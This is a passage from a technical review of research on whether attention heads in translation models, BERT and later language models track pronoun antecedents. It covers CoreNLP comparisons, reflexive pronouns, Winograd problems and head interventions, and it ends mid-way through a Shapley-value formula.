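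The paper doesn't estimate how often that happens, but the table provides enough data to do so. If the noun rules are always right when a sentence has only one noun, their scores imply that such sentences make up between 42% and 48% of the examples for "it", a little less than the "most" stated in the paper. Attention must then have gone to a word in the antecedent in just over 80% of these sentences, and to some other word in the rest, even though there was no competing noun.

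The most informative examples are those with several nouns, where attention beats the best simple rule by 6 points for "it", 4 for "you" and 6 for "I". The last noun is the best guess for "it", but the first noun is much better for "you" and "I", whose antecedents are often names, titles or words like "Mom" and "honey". The same attention layer outperforms the better rule for all three pronouns, so it has learned more than a preference for one end of the sentence.

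In the captions for these results, the examples have at least one noun in the context, but in the text they have more than one. The text must be right. Every example has at least one noun, the antecedent, so the captions' definition would have included the full set and given the same scores. Choosing a random noun would also have scored higher than 40% if many of the sentences had only one.

### Agreement with people

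CoreNLP makes mistakes, so attention could agree with it partly by making the same ones. Voita and colleagues therefore drew 500 random examples of "it" from the set with several nouns and asked people to mark the antecedent or say there was none. The assessors linked "it" to a noun in the previous sentence in 79% of the examples, or about 395. On these, CoreNLP was right 77% of the time, attention 72%, and choosing the last noun 54%.

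Attention scored higher against human judgements than against CoreNLP's, where it had scored 58%. Some of its apparent errors in the earlier test must therefore have been CoreNLP's. The two methods also tended to fail on different examples. The counts below come from applying the paper's percentages to 395 examples.

| | CoreNLP right | CoreNLP wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention right | 53% (about 209) | 19% (about 75) |
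| Attention wrong | 24% (about 95) | 4% (about 16) |

Voita and colleagues don't test whether CoreNLP's 77% is reliably better than attention's 72%, but these counts are enough for a rough calculation. Only the examples where exactly one method was right help show which is better, and there are about 170 of those. If the methods were equally good, each would be right on about 85 of them, give or take 6.5 (one standard deviation). CoreNLP was right on about 95. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in seven, so the data don't clearly show that CoreNLP is better. Attention's 18-point lead over the last noun, however, is too large to be chance on 395 examples, however much the two methods' errors overlap.

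At least one of the two methods, attention and CoreNLP, was right in 96% of the examples. Attention found the antecedent in about 83% of the cases that CoreNLP got wrong, compared with 69% of those that CoreNLP got right. In one example that CoreNLP got wrong, "it" attended strongly to its antecedent, "heart". The attention layer was clearly not just reproducing what a standard resolver does. However, a system would have to choose the right method for each example to get close to 96%.

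### How CoreNLP shaped the comparison

CoreNLP was one of the systems compared, and it was also used to select the examples. The test included only examples in which CoreNLP had linked "it" to a noun in the previous sentence. This excluded cases where CoreNLP missed the link altogether, and missed links are a large part of a resolver's errors. The translation model might have attended to the right noun in some of those cases.

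Filtering by assessors again raised CoreNLP's score. In the 21% of examples that the researchers dropped, assessors found no noun in the previous sentence for "it" to refer to, so CoreNLP's link was wrong. Over all 500 examples, about 61% of its links were right (77% of the 395 kept, divided by 500). The attention layer can't be marked wrong for this because, like BERT's heads, it never predicts whether a pronoun has an antecedent.

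Voita and colleagues also don't say which of CoreNLP's three coreference resolvers they used. One is the rule-based system of Lee and colleagues, on which Clark and colleagues modelled the four rules they compared with BERT. The other two, a statistical system with hand-designed features and a neural network, learned from annotated text. In Stanford's CoreNLP documentation, the three systems' F1 scores on the English CoNLL-2012 data are 49.5 for the rules, 56.2 for the statistical system and 60.0 for the neural one. According to Stanford NLP's web page *Stanford Deterministic Coreference Resolution System*, the newer systems became the default in December 2015. If Voita and colleagues kept the default settings for their 2018 paper, they would not have used the rules.

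So the translation model's 72% against 77% can't simply be treated as a second comparison with a rule-based resolver, alongside BERT's 65% against 69%. The tasks also differ a good deal, since the translation test covers one pronoun with an antecedent in the previous sentence, while the OntoNotes test covers every type of mention.

In *Evaluating and Improving the Coreference Capabilities of Machine Translation Models*, Yehudai, Cattan and colleagues (2023) found that dedicated English resolvers handled coreference far better than all the translation systems they tested. They inferred from the translations which mentions a system had treated as coreferent. The tests covered several open-source and commercial systems, translating from English into six languages, on three difficult sets of examples. A near tie in attention therefore doesn't mean that translation models handle reference nearly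 as well as resolvers do.

### An average over eight heads

To get the 72% figure, Voita and colleagues averaged the attention weights of all eight heads in the layer that reads the previous sentence, then looked for the most-attended word. Suppose one head gives the antecedent a weight of 0.9 and the other seven give it 0.05 each. The average is about 0.156. It would be the same if all eight heads gave the antecedent 0.156, so the average doesn't show whether one head attends to it strongly or all eight do so weakly.

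Averaging attention over the eight heads can also hide one head that tracks reference well. If one head gives the antecedent a weight of 0.9 while the other seven give it none and give some other word 0.2 each, the other word has the higher average, 0.175 to 0.113. The best single head could therefore have scored higher than 72%. It is also possible that all eight scored lower and that averaging cancelled out some of their errors. Later work, such as *Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models* (2024), examines heads individually.

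Yin, Fernandes and colleagues (2021), in *Do Context-Aware Translation Models Pay the Right Attention?*, also compared individual heads with human judgements, for English–French translation. They showed 20 professional translators subtitles with an ambiguous "it" or "they" and two French versions that differed in the gender of the pronoun. The translators chose the version they thought was right and highlighted the words that had helped them most, which produced about 14,000 annotated examples. They chose correctly 96.0% of the time when the antecedent was in the text they saw, and 75.4% when it wasn't.

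The translation model in this study was an ordinary transformer that read the current sentence joined to the five previous ones, in both languages. On 1,000 examples, the best encoder head gave 0.61 of the pronoun's attention to the words that people had highlighted as useful, compared with 0.04 if attention were spread evenly. The best head connecting the French side to the English gave them only 0.13, and the best head within the French side gave them 0.10.

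These words were not always antecedents, though. In the English text, the translators highlighted more pronouns than nouns (2,676 against 1,550), and another English "it" doesn't show which gender the French pronoun needs. They relied more on the French text, where they highlighted the antecedent 3,853 times, compared with 1,297 times in the English. The model's attention aligned best with the translators' highlights in the English text, which they used less. Two translators given the same context agreed on the pronoun 91% of the time, but their highlights had an average overlap of 0.52 F1.

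Yin and colleagues then tested whether the model used the highlighted words by hiding them. With the full context, it ranked the correct French version above the incorrect one in 82.5% of the examples. Hiding the highlighted words lowered this to 75.1%, and hiding a random tenth of the context words lowered it to 76.0%. They conclude that the model didn't use the relevant context. This may be too strong. Judging by the score for even attention, the highlighted words made up only about 4% of the text, yet hiding them lowered accuracy slightly more than hiding a probably larger number of random words. The model seems to have used the highlighted words, but less than an attention weight of 0.61 might suggest.

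Researchers can also estimate how much a model uses an antecedent without looking at attention weights. *On Measuring Context Utilization in Document-Level MT Systems* (2024) calculates what share of the prediction of a French pronoun comes from each part of the input. The context marked by humans contributed a smaller share in a model with a separate context encoder than in one that joined the sentences together. Voita and colleagues' model also has a separate context encoder, which makes it easy to inspect but may also make it use context less effectively in general.

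### Earlier results from recurrent models

Two earlier studies looked for similar patterns in recurrent translation models, which read and write one word at a time and pass a vector from each step to the next. Tiedemann and Scherrer (2017), in *Neural Machine Translation with Extended Context*, trained German–English models on subtitles with the previous subtitle as extra input. On average, 4.9% of the attention for English words in the translation went to the previous subtitle. The figure was 12.9% for "she", 10.8% for "he", 10.0% for "it" and 9.9% for "they". As in the Russian study, the figure was higher still for words like "yes" and "yeah", at about 26%.

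The model thus attended to earlier text more for pronouns than for most words, but Tiedemann and Scherrer didn't measure how often this attention went to the antecedent. They gave individual examples and called their evidence anecdotal. In one, the German *siehst du sie?* could mean "do you see her?" or "do you see them?", and the model correctly wrote "them". It gave a weight of 0.031 to the plural verb *sind* ("are") in the previous sentence, much more than to other words there. A count of attention to antecedents would have missed this useful clue because it was a verb.

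They also checked by hand 565 translations of *sie* and *Sie* from another version of the model, which translated both subtitles together. It got 79.1% of the plural cases right, compared with 69.8% without context, but there were only 86 plural cases and the difference was not statistically significant. In this version, pronouns were not among the words that attended most to the other subtitle.

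Bawden, Sennrich and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Discourse Phenomena in Neural Machine Translation*, saw no increased attention between a translated pronoun and its antecedent in the source text. Their models were also recurrent and translated English subtitles into French. They report the attention result in a short passage without figures, so it is hard to judge how closely they looked.

Their test set helps to explain the result. In one group of examples, the first sentence contains "flies" and the second contains "I'll kill it for you". The set includes versions where "flies" is translated as *mouches*, which is feminine, and others where it is *moucherons*, which is masculine. The right pronoun depends on the French noun, so attending to the English one isn't enough to choose it. All the models with a separate encoder for the previous sentence scored no better than chance (50%)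 unless they also translated that sentence again. The best model, which did, scored 72.5%. Bawden and colleagues suggest that the information passed from step to step inside the decoder and therefore didn't show up in the attention weights.

Voita and colleagues similarly attribute the difference from their own finding to their model's lack of recurrent connections, which means that information about the previous sentence can't bypass the attention layer. The studies also measured different links. The recurrent models' attention ran from the pronoun in the translation to the source text, while the Russian study measured attention from the English "it" to English words. The results are compatible, but they show that a model can use an antecedent without any visible attention to it.

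The French example also points to a limit of the Russian model, which doesn't take its own translation of the previous sentence as input. It can only infer the pronoun's gender from how the English noun is usually translated. If the previous translation used a less common word with a different gender, the pronoun could be wrong even when "it" attended to the right noun.

### Context or training noise?

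A more basic objection is that the extra encoder might improve translation without using the context. Small training sets make a model prone to overfitting, or learning details of the training examples that don't carry over to new text. Adding random noise during training reduces overfitting. Dropout, a standard method, does this by setting randomly chosen entries of the model's vectors to zero. An encoder that feeds in a loosely related sentence could have a similar effect.

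Kim, Tran and Ney (2019) made an early version of this argument in *When and Why is Document-level Context Useful in Neural Machine Translation?*. Their context-aware models beat the sentence-by-sentence ones by 1.1 BLEU points for English–Italian and 1.4 for English–German. When they raised dropout from 0.1 to 0.3, all the scores went up, and the sentence-by-sentence models moved ahead by 0.2 and 0.3 points.

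They also had a native-level speaker of each target language inspect the 1,625 sentences that had improved with context. The previous sentence explained only 7.5% of the improvements, and just 23 sentences involved coreference, 21 of them in Italian. However, these texts were talks and news, while the Russian study used film dialogue, in which a short line often depends on the one before.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Does Multi-Encoder Help?*, tested the idea on Voita and colleagues' English–Russian data. They trained models with the real previous sentence, with random words in its place, or with one fixed sentence every time. The scores below are for a design that, like the original, uses a gate to mix in the context before the decoder.

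| Context in training and testing | BLEU, dropout 0.1 | BLEU, dropout 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30.3 | 31.1 |
| Previous sentence | 30.9 | 31.1 |
| Random words | 30.7 | 31.1 |
| One fixed sentence | 30.8 | 31.1 |

Random words give most of the benefit of the real sentence when dropout is low, and nothing helps when dropout is high. Li and colleagues conclude that the context encoder works mainly as a source of noise. Adding random numbers directly to the encoder's output did as well or slightly better, scoring 31.3 on the Russian data.

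Voita and colleagues foresaw the objection and tested the model with random context to answer it. They trained it on real previous sentences and shuffled them only for testing. BLEU fell from 30.14 to 29.69. If the encoder had only supplied noise during training, the trained model should have done equally well with any sentence, so the drop shows that its translations depended on the content of the context. With shuffled context, the model still scored 0.23 points higher than the model without context, about a third of the original 0.68-point gain. This remaining gain could be a benefit of noisy training, although Voita and colleagues regard the two scores as similar.

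A model trained only on random words can learn to ignore them, so its good score doesn't show that a model trained on real sentences ignores those too. The drop with shuffled sentences doesn't show that context was necessary for the gain in overall BLEU, since better dropout might have produced the same gain. Li and colleagues ran a test closer to the shuffling one for English–German, switching off the context encoder after training it on real sentences. BLEU didn't fall, and in the design with the gate before the decoder it rose from 30.7 to 31.1. They report no such test for Russian.

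Li and colleagues also used only overall BLEU, which is a poor measure of pronoun translation. The gains of 4.8 points for feminine "it" and 0.3 for masculine are harder to attribute to noise, because noise contains no information about whether a particular noun is feminine in Russian. But a better-trained model might also make fewer pronoun errors by using clues within the sentence, and Voita and colleagues don't report the scores by gender with shuffled context.

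In *A Case Study on Context Encoding in Multi-Encoder based Document-Level Neural Machine Translation*, Appicharla, Gain and Pal (2023) trained models with the two previous sentences, two random sentences or a mixture as context. They tested the models on ContraPro, a large set of *er*, *sie* and *es* examples from German subtitles, and found that a model could do well even with random context. A good pronoun score is therefore not enough to show that a model has used the antecedent. However, when they analysed the encoder's vectors, they found that the context encoder did supply information about the wider text. Training on the mixture generally worked better than training on either kind of context alone.

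## Constructed sentences: reflexive pronouns and Winograd problems

In ordinary text, a pronoun often refers to the most recent person or thing that fits it, and a repeated name usually refers to the same person. A head that attends to nearby nouns, or to copies of the same word, can therefore score well on news or film subtitles. Researchers can write sentences in which these shortcuts give the wrong answer, and BERT's attention does much worse on them. Averaged over heads, the attention from "himself" is divided almost evenly between the right noun and the wrong ones. On Winograd problems, a method that combines all of BERT's heads picks the right noun about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

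### "Himself" and its distractors

*Open Sesame* (Lin, Tan and Frank, 2019) tested BERT-base on reflexive pronouns. Grammar tightly restricts which nouns can be their antecedents. In "the lord that can hurt the prince could comfort himself", "himself" must refer to the lord. "The prince" is nearer and also masculine, but it is inside the relative clause "that can hurt the prince", and a reflexive outside that clause can't refer back to it. Grammarians call such a noun inaccessible. A rule that picks the nearest noun of the right gender would wrongly choose "the prince".

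For each layer, Lin and colleagues averaged the attention between "himself" and each noun phrase over the 12 heads, and calculated what share of it went to the right phrase. Their confusion score is the negative logarithm of that share:

$$\text{conf}_l = -\log_2 \frac{a_l(x_1)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_l(x_i)}$$

Here $x_1$ is the antecedent, the other $x_i$ are the distractors, and $a_l(x_i)$ is the average attention in layer *l* to all the words of phrase $x_i$. Suppose "the lord" gets 0.06 of the attention on average, "the prince" gets 0.04, and the remaining 0.90 goes elsewhere. The 0.90 does not affect the score. The lord's share is 0.06 out of 0.10, or 60%, which gives a score of 0.74. A score of 0 means the prince got nothing. An even split gives 1 with two noun phrases and about 1.58 with three.

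Lin and colleagues generated 10,000 sentences of each of eight types and averaged the scores over all 12 layers. The last column below shows each score converted back into a share.

| Example | Even split | Confusion score | Share for "the lord" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the lord could comfort the wizard by himself | 1 | 1.01 | 50% |
| the lord could comfort the witch by himself | 1 | 0.92 | 53% |
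| the lord that can hurt the prince could comfort himself | 1 | 0.99 | 50% |
| the lord that can hurt the princess could comfort himself | 1 | 0.89 | 54% |
| the lord that can hurt the prince could comfort the wizard by himself | 1.58 | 1.57 | 34% |
| the lord that can hurt the princess could comfort the wizard by himself | 1.58 | 1.52 | 35% |
| the lord that can hurt the prince could comfort the witch by himself | 1.58 | 1.49 | 36% |
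| the lord that can hurt the princess could comfort the witch by himself | 1.58 | 1.39 | 38% |

Not all of these scores count against BERT. In the three types with a wizard, "himself" could also refer to the wizard, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge, so an even split between the lord and the wizard, which would score 1, would be reasonable. The other five types have only one possible antecedent, so the ideal score is 0, and BERT's scores are far from it. The most telling result is the 0.99 for the lord and the prince, where grammar is the only clue and the average attention hardly favours either noun.

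Lin and colleagues fitted a linear model to the scores to separate the effects of gender and grammatical accessibility. A distractor of the same gender as "himself" raised the score by 0.08 to 0.10 more than one of the other gender. Accessibility had a smaller effect. An accessible distractor raised the score by 0.03 more than one in a relative clause if both matched "himself" in gender, and by 0.01 more if neither did. All these effects are statistically significant, but almost any effect would be with so many sentences.

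The score also fell by 0.03 with each layer, or about 0.33 from the first layer to the last. For the lord and the prince, the fitted line drops from about 1.20 to 0.87. The lord would then get about 55% of the shared attention in the top layer, which is still much closer to an even split than to a clear choice.

People seem to be better than BERT at separating reflexives from their distractors. Lin and colleagues cite a reading study in which nouns in the wrong grammatical position affected how people processed subject-verb agreement, but not how they processed reflexives. They conclude that BERT's attention is sensitive to grammatical structure, but less sharply than human readers are.

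### Twelve heads in one number

The confusion score averages the 12 heads of a layer before comparing the nouns, so it could hide a single head that reliably finds the antecedent, as could Voita and colleagues' average over eight heads. Lin and colleagues report scores by layer, not by head, so their results are compatible with head 5-4's accuracy on ordinary text. Averaging can also cancel out real effects. *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* (2023) describes heads that responded to distractors in complementary ways for the same kind of grammatical link, and warns that this makes it hard to define one attention-based measure for a whole model.

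Another experiment in *Open Sesame* suggests that BERT has more grammatical information than the averages show. Lin and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognize a sentence's main auxiliary verb from that verb's vector alone. They trained it on sentences like "the cat will sleep", where the main auxiliary is also the first one, and tested it on sentences like "the cat that can meow will sleep", where it isn't. The classifier could have learned to pick the first auxiliary, but on vectors from layers 4 to 11 of BERT-base it picked the right one almost every time. BERT's vectors therefore distinguish a main clause from a relative clause, as the example of the lord and the prince requires. Testing whether some head uses this distinction for "himself" would require intervention. In GPT-2 small, a left-to-right model, *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*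 (2023) traced the handling of reflexives mainly to the attention in layer 6.

### How Winograd problems work

Grammar determines who "himself" refers to, but not who "they" refers to in Terry Winograd's original example from 1972: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen, but if "feared" becomes "advocated", it means the demonstrators. Around 2010, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed using such pairs of sentences to test machine intelligence. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) recounts the test's history.

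Any clue that doesn't depend on the changed word, such as recency, grammatical role or gender, points to the same noun in both sentences of a pair, so it is right in one and wrong in the other. A program that relies only on such clues will score 50%.

Levesque also set rules to exclude problems with easier solutions. A pair about women who stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant or carcinogenic isn't allowed, since pills can't be pregnant. Nor is one about a racecar and a school bus where the changed word is "fast" or "slow", because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. Some problems in the standard set of 273 break the second rule. Kocijan and colleagues cite an analysis which found that simple word associations can solve 37 of them. In one, a tree has crashed through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired or removed, and people usually repair roofs and remove trees.

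Good pairs are hard to write. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the originals, managed about three an hour. He and others therefore also collected pronouns from published writing for Pronoun Disambiguation Problems (PDP). In one from *Little Women*, Mrs. March brings a mother something to eat and drink, "while she dressed the little baby" as tenderly as if it were her own. The comparison makes clear that "she" is not the baby's mother, so "she" must be Mrs. March. These problems are not paired with a similar sentence that has the opposite answer, so sentence structure can reveal the answer, which here is the subject of the previous clause.

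### The Maximum Attention Score

Klein and Nabi (2019), in *Attention Is (not) All You Need for Commonsense Reasoning*, used BERT-base's attention to solve both kinds of problem without any further training. Their Maximum Attention Score works like this:

1. In each of the 144 heads, take the attention between the pronoun and each candidate noun.
2. Keep the highest value in each head and set the others to zero.
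3. For each candidate, add up the values it has kept across all heads.
4. Divide by the total for all candidates, so that the scores add up to one, and choose the candidate with the highest score.

Here is the calculation for "it" in the chicken sentence, with invented weights and only three heads.

| | chicken | road |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Head A | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Head B | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Head C | 0.04 | 0.10 |
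| Plain sum | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Sum of the values kept | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Maximum Attention Score | 0.58 | 0.42 |

The road gets the most attention in two of the three heads and in the plain sum. The chicken has the highest Maximum Attention Score because that score leaves out the 0.20 that the road received in head A. A noun can therefore score highest either by coming first in many heads or by getting a lot of attention in a few.

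Using all the heads avoids having to choose one, which matters on a small test. If all 144 heads guessed at random between two nouns, the chance that at least one got 41 or more out of 60 right would be more than one in three.

Klein and Nabi's method solved 41 of 60 PDP problems (68.3%). The best earlier system, which was trained on examples and used three databases of facts, had solved 40 (66.7%), one fewer. The standard error is about 6 points, and the 95% confidence interval for the new result runs from roughly 57% to 80%. The method is probably better than guessing, but the set is too small to show that it beats its rivals. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues point out that about 100 problems are plenty for the original purpose of such tests, which was to distinguish a machine that scores near 50% from people who score around 95%.

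On the 273 Winograd problems, Klein and Nabi's method scored 60.3%, with a confidence interval of roughly 54% to 66%. The pairing of the sentences makes this modest figure more informative than it looks. Let *b* be the fraction of pairs in which a method gets both sentences right and *w* the fraction in which it gets both wrong. In the remaining pairs it gets one of the two right. Its accuracy is then

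$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(b - w)$$

so an accuracy of 60.3% means that *b* exceeds *w* by about 0.21. In at least a fifth of the pairs, then, the method switched to the other noun, correctly, when the word changed. Recency can't explain that. Word association can explain some of it, as with roofs and repairs, and Klein and Nabi don't report separate scores for the problems that are open to this shortcut.

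### The same method on 2,325 problems

Tikhonov and Ryabinin (2021), in *It's All in the Heads*, tested the Maximum Attention Score on a larger collection of Winograd problems in six languages. With multilingual BERT, it scored 52.3% on 2,325 English problems. The standard error is about 1 point, so this score is barely distinguishable from guessing.

This experiment used a different model and different problems from the earlier one, so it isn't a direct repeat. The problems are unlikely to explain the lower score, because most come from a collection that has looser rules than Levesque's and that other researchers consider easier. The model is a likelier reason, since the method scored 57.2% on the same problems with XLM-R-Large, a bigger multilingual model with 24 layers of 16 heads.

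The models' predictions support this explanation. In *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues (2019) hid the pronoun and compared the probabilities that BERT-base gave to the two nouns as fillers. Tikhonov and Ryabinin did the same for the multilingual models.

| Model | English problems | Predicting the hidden noun | Maximum Attention Score |
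| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-base | 273 | 56.4% | 60.3% |
| Multilingual BERT | 2,325 | 53.6% | 52.3% |
| XLM-R-Large | 2,325 | 58.8% | 57.2% |

The two methods are within 4 points of each other for every model. Attention did poorly on these problems, but so did the models themselves, so they may have encoded little information about the right answer for any head to reflect. BERT-base also did better on the word-association problems when predicting the hidden noun, getting 64.9% of them right but only 55.1% of the rest.

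*Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding* (Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues, 2023) scored models on whole pairs instead. BERT-base preferred the right noun in both sentences in only 11% of 200 pairs. Guessing independently on each sentence would have given 25%, so BERT must often have preferred the same noun whichever word the sentence contained. The changed word shifted its preference in the right direction in 59.5% of pairs, but usually not far enough to reverse it. When Yamakoshi and colleagues hid the changed word and made the verb's number ("wasn't" or "weren't") reveal the answer, BERT chose correctly in both sentences in 81.5% of pairs. BERT therefore struggled mainly to use the meaning of the changed word, and less to link a gap to a noun.

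### A classifier over all the heads

The Maximum Attention Score treats all heads alike, although some of them probably have nothing to do with reference. Tikhonov and Ryabinin therefore trained a classifier to decide how much weight each head should get. They hid the pronoun, measured the attention between each of the two nouns and the gap in every head, and subtracted the second noun's value from the first's. The classifier is a logistic regression:

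$$P(\text{first noun is right}) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_h w_h\,(a_{h,1} - a_{h,2})\Big)$$

Here, $a_{h,1}$ and $a_{h,2}$ are the attention values for the two nouns in head *h*. Training sets one weight $w_h$ for each head, plus the constant *b*, but doesn't change the language model. A weight can be negative, so a head that regularly attends more to the wrong noun is also useful. Attention from the noun to the gap worked slightly better than attention from the gap to the noun, even though one would expect a pronoun to attend to its antecedent.

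Training a classifier on the attention of multilingual BERT's heads helped little. After training on English problems, the classifier got 57.5% of those same problems right, 52.7% of held-out English problems, and an average of 54.2% on the other languages. Multilingual BERT is therefore unlikely to have a head that solves these problems well, because the classifier could have given that head most of the weight. This isn't conclusive, since the standard settings that Tikhonov and Ryabinin used penalize large weights, and differences in attention are often so small that they need large weights to have an effect.

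With XLM-R-Large, the classifier did much better, scoring 67.2% on held-out English problems and averaging 66.7% on the other languages. Training the whole of XLM-R on the English problems raised these scores to 83.3% on English and 74.7% on the other languages, so the attention weights captured only part of what the model could learn to do. When the training problems were in French, Japanese, Russian or Portuguese, however, the classifier transferred to other languages better than the fully trained model did.

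### Five heads for six languages

Tikhonov and Ryabinin then looked for heads that were useful in every language. They trained a classifier for each language, ranked XLM-R's 384 heads by the size of their weights in each classifier, and picked the five with the best average rank. All five are in the upper layers. The table compares classifiers that use all the heads, these five, or five random ones. Each figure is the average accuracy on the languages the classifier was not trained on.

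| Training language | All 384 heads | Five shared heads | Five random heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 66.7% | 66.3% | 63.9% |
| French | 63.6% | 64.8% | 59.0% |
| Japanese | 67.4% | 66.5% | 64.2% |
| Russian | 65.7% | 65.5% | 63.3% |
| Portuguese | 67.4% | 66.3% | 64.0% |
| Chinese | 50.6% | 47.4% | 58.3% |

The Chinese set has only 16 problems, so its result means very little. In the other five languages, the five shared heads did about as well as all 384 together. Using only those heads also raised the Maximum Attention Score on the English problems from 57.2% to 65.8%, whereas five random heads gave 57.8%. Much of the weakness of Klein and Nabi's method on XLM-R therefore came from including useless heads.

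The result is less striking than "five heads for six languages" suggests. The languages aren't independent tests, because the French and Portuguese problems, among others, are translations of English Winograd problems. A classifier trained in one language is therefore often tested on the same situations in another. The heads were also chosen using labelled problems from these same collections, so the improved Maximum Attention Score, unlike the original, needs training data.

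Classifiers with five random heads were also only about 2 to 6 points behind those with the shared five. Many of XLM-R's heads must therefore contain some information about the right noun, though the shared heads may be the clearest places to find it.

### World knowledge, or a choice made elsewhere?

Tikhonov and Ryabinin interpret the shared heads as evidence of "universal reasoning capabilities", but the attention weights alone don't justify this. In the chicken sentence, earlier layers may already have used "tired" to make the vector for "it" represent something alive. The head would then only have to match that vector with the one animal in the sentence, and the knowledge that "tired" describes living things would be in the earlier layers.

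The classifier experiment is especially open to this explanation because the pronoun was hidden. XLM-R is trained to predict hidden words, so by the upper layers the vector at the gap may already represent the noun the model will predict. Any head that connects similar vectors would then link the gap with that noun, and the attention would result from the model's prediction rather than cause it. This would also explain why so many random heads were informative. But a head could also contribute to the prediction, for instance if its query and key matrices match tiredness with animals.

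Klein and Nabi later trained a model's attention directly in *Attention-based Contrastive Learning for Winograd Schemas* (2021). They trained RoBERTa-large on pairs of sentences without labels for the correct noun. They rewarded it for attending to one noun in the first sentence and the other noun in the second, across all the heads of its last layers, and for giving the two nouns clearly different probabilities. Its accuracy on Winograd problems rose from 67.7% to 84.1%, or to 81.0% with the attention reward alone.

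Before this training, RoBERTa attended to the right noun hardly more than to the wrong one. The average difference in the last three layers was 0.020, compared with 0.306 afterwards. Yet the model already preferred the right noun about two times in three. A model can evidently favour the right noun without attending to it much more on average, although that average could again hide a few accurate heads. The improvement also doesn't prove that the choice is now made in the heads, because training adjusted the whole network and could have changed their attention by improving the vectors they compare. To find out where the choice is made, researchers have to alter particular heads and see whether the answer changes, as Yamakoshi and colleagues did by swapping internal values between the two sentences of a pair.

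### Winograd problems after BERT

Most of these experiments used models that were bad at Winograd problems, but models soon improved. The best entry in the only official competition, in 2016, scored 58% on pronoun disambiguation problems (PDPs). By November 2019, a version of RoBERTa had reached 90.1% on the 273 Winograd problems after further training on WinoGrande, a collection of about 44,000 similar problems written by crowd workers. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues consider the original challenge largely overcome, though they don't think that solving it demonstrates common sense.

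Models without such special training improved too. In Yamakoshi and colleagues' tests, BERT-base got both sentences right in 11% of pairs, while GPT-4 did so in 51%, or 67% when it reasoned step by step before answering. WinoGrande has also proved easier for large language models than its creators expected. In *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset*, Ojastu, Kuulmets and colleagues (2025) translated the 1,767 test problems and found that 89 (5%) were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct. Given these flaws and a human accuracy of 94%, differences between models that score above 94% are weak evidence of how well they handle pronouns.

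Skill at Winograd problems doesn't guarantee skill with ordinary pronouns either. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (Porada, 2025) compared Llama 3.1 70B, a general language model from Meta, with Maverick, a system trained specifically to resolve coreference. Llama did better on Winograd problems but worse on certain pronouns from real texts, which people would usually consider easier. The two kinds of test seem to draw on partly different abilities. The heads that pick the right noun in Winograd pairs may therefore not be the ones that matter in a news article, so a head like 5-4, which does well on news, may help little with Winograd problems.

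## Intervening on attention in BERT and later language models

A limited search found no study that changes what BERT's head 5-4 does and then measures coreference. The nearest tests in BERT remove ten heads at once or flatten the attention of a whole layer, and both make BERT worse at some reflexive pronouns. Two later studies traced the effects of individual heads on pronouns in ALBERT, a relative of BERT, and in Qwen3-1.7B, a small left-to-right model from Alibaba.

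### Removing, flattening and swapping

In the chicken example, a head gave "it" the vector (2.57, 0.38), which is mostly information about an animal. The table shows what three common interventions would do to that vector. For the swap, suppose that the head switches its weights on "chicken" and "road" when "tired" becomes "wide".

| Intervention | Weights on "chicken", "road", "it" | What "it" receives |
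| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.844, 0.114, 0.042 | (2.57, 0.38) |
| Removing the head | none | (0, 0) |
| Flattening its attention | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | (1.33, 1.33) |
| Swapping in its output from the "wide" sentence | 0.114, 0.844, 0.042 | (0.38, 2.57) |

Removing the head tests whether the model needs anything the head passes on, which may include much besides the antecedent. Fekete and Bjerva (2024), in *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, also point out that a head never outputs only zeros in normal use, so some of the damage may come from the zeros rather than from the loss of the head's information.

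Flattening a head is a narrower test than removing it. The head still passes on content from every word, but gives each word equal weight. If the model does just as well, it doesn't matter where the head attends. *How Far Does BERT Look At* (2020) applies both methods to groups of heads in BERT-large and scores the model on a question-answering test. Flattening the heads with dense attention, which spread their weight over many tokens, reduced accuracy by less than 10%. Removing the heads with diagonal attention, where each token attends to itself or its neighbours, left the model unable to do the task. A large drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a head does something as sophisticated as coreference, because a model can depend just as much on heads that only attend to nearby words.

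Swapping is the most specific of the three. The two sentences are nearly identical, so the swap changes only what depends on the difference between them. The swapped-in vector is also one the model actually produces for some sentence. But swapping can't detect a head that does the same thing in both sentences. A head that marks "it" as a pronoun that needs an antecedent might be essential, but a swap between "tired" and "wide" would have no effect on that head.

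### Backup heads

Suppose heads A and B can both find antecedents, and a model gets 90% of pronouns right if at least one of them works and 50% if neither does. Removing either head alone doesn't change accuracy, so removing heads one at a time won't show that either matters. B may not even look like a coreference head while A is working. If B takes over only when A is removed, it is called a backup head.

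Testing heads one at a time can also lead to the opposite error, overstating their combined effect. If the model needs both heads to reach 90%, removing either one lowers its score by 40 points. Adding the two results gives 80 points, although the model only had 40 to lose. Yamakoshi and colleagues warn that their own study of single heads is open to both errors, and that testing every combination isn't feasible. BERT-base's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, which would be feasible to test, but about 2 × 10⁴³ combinations of all sizes.

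A partial solution is to measure what a head adds to many random combinations of other heads. Fekete and Bjerva do this with Shapley values, which economists use to divide a reward among people who earned it together:

$$\varphi_h = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{A \in Q}\big[V(A \cup h) - V(A)\big]$$

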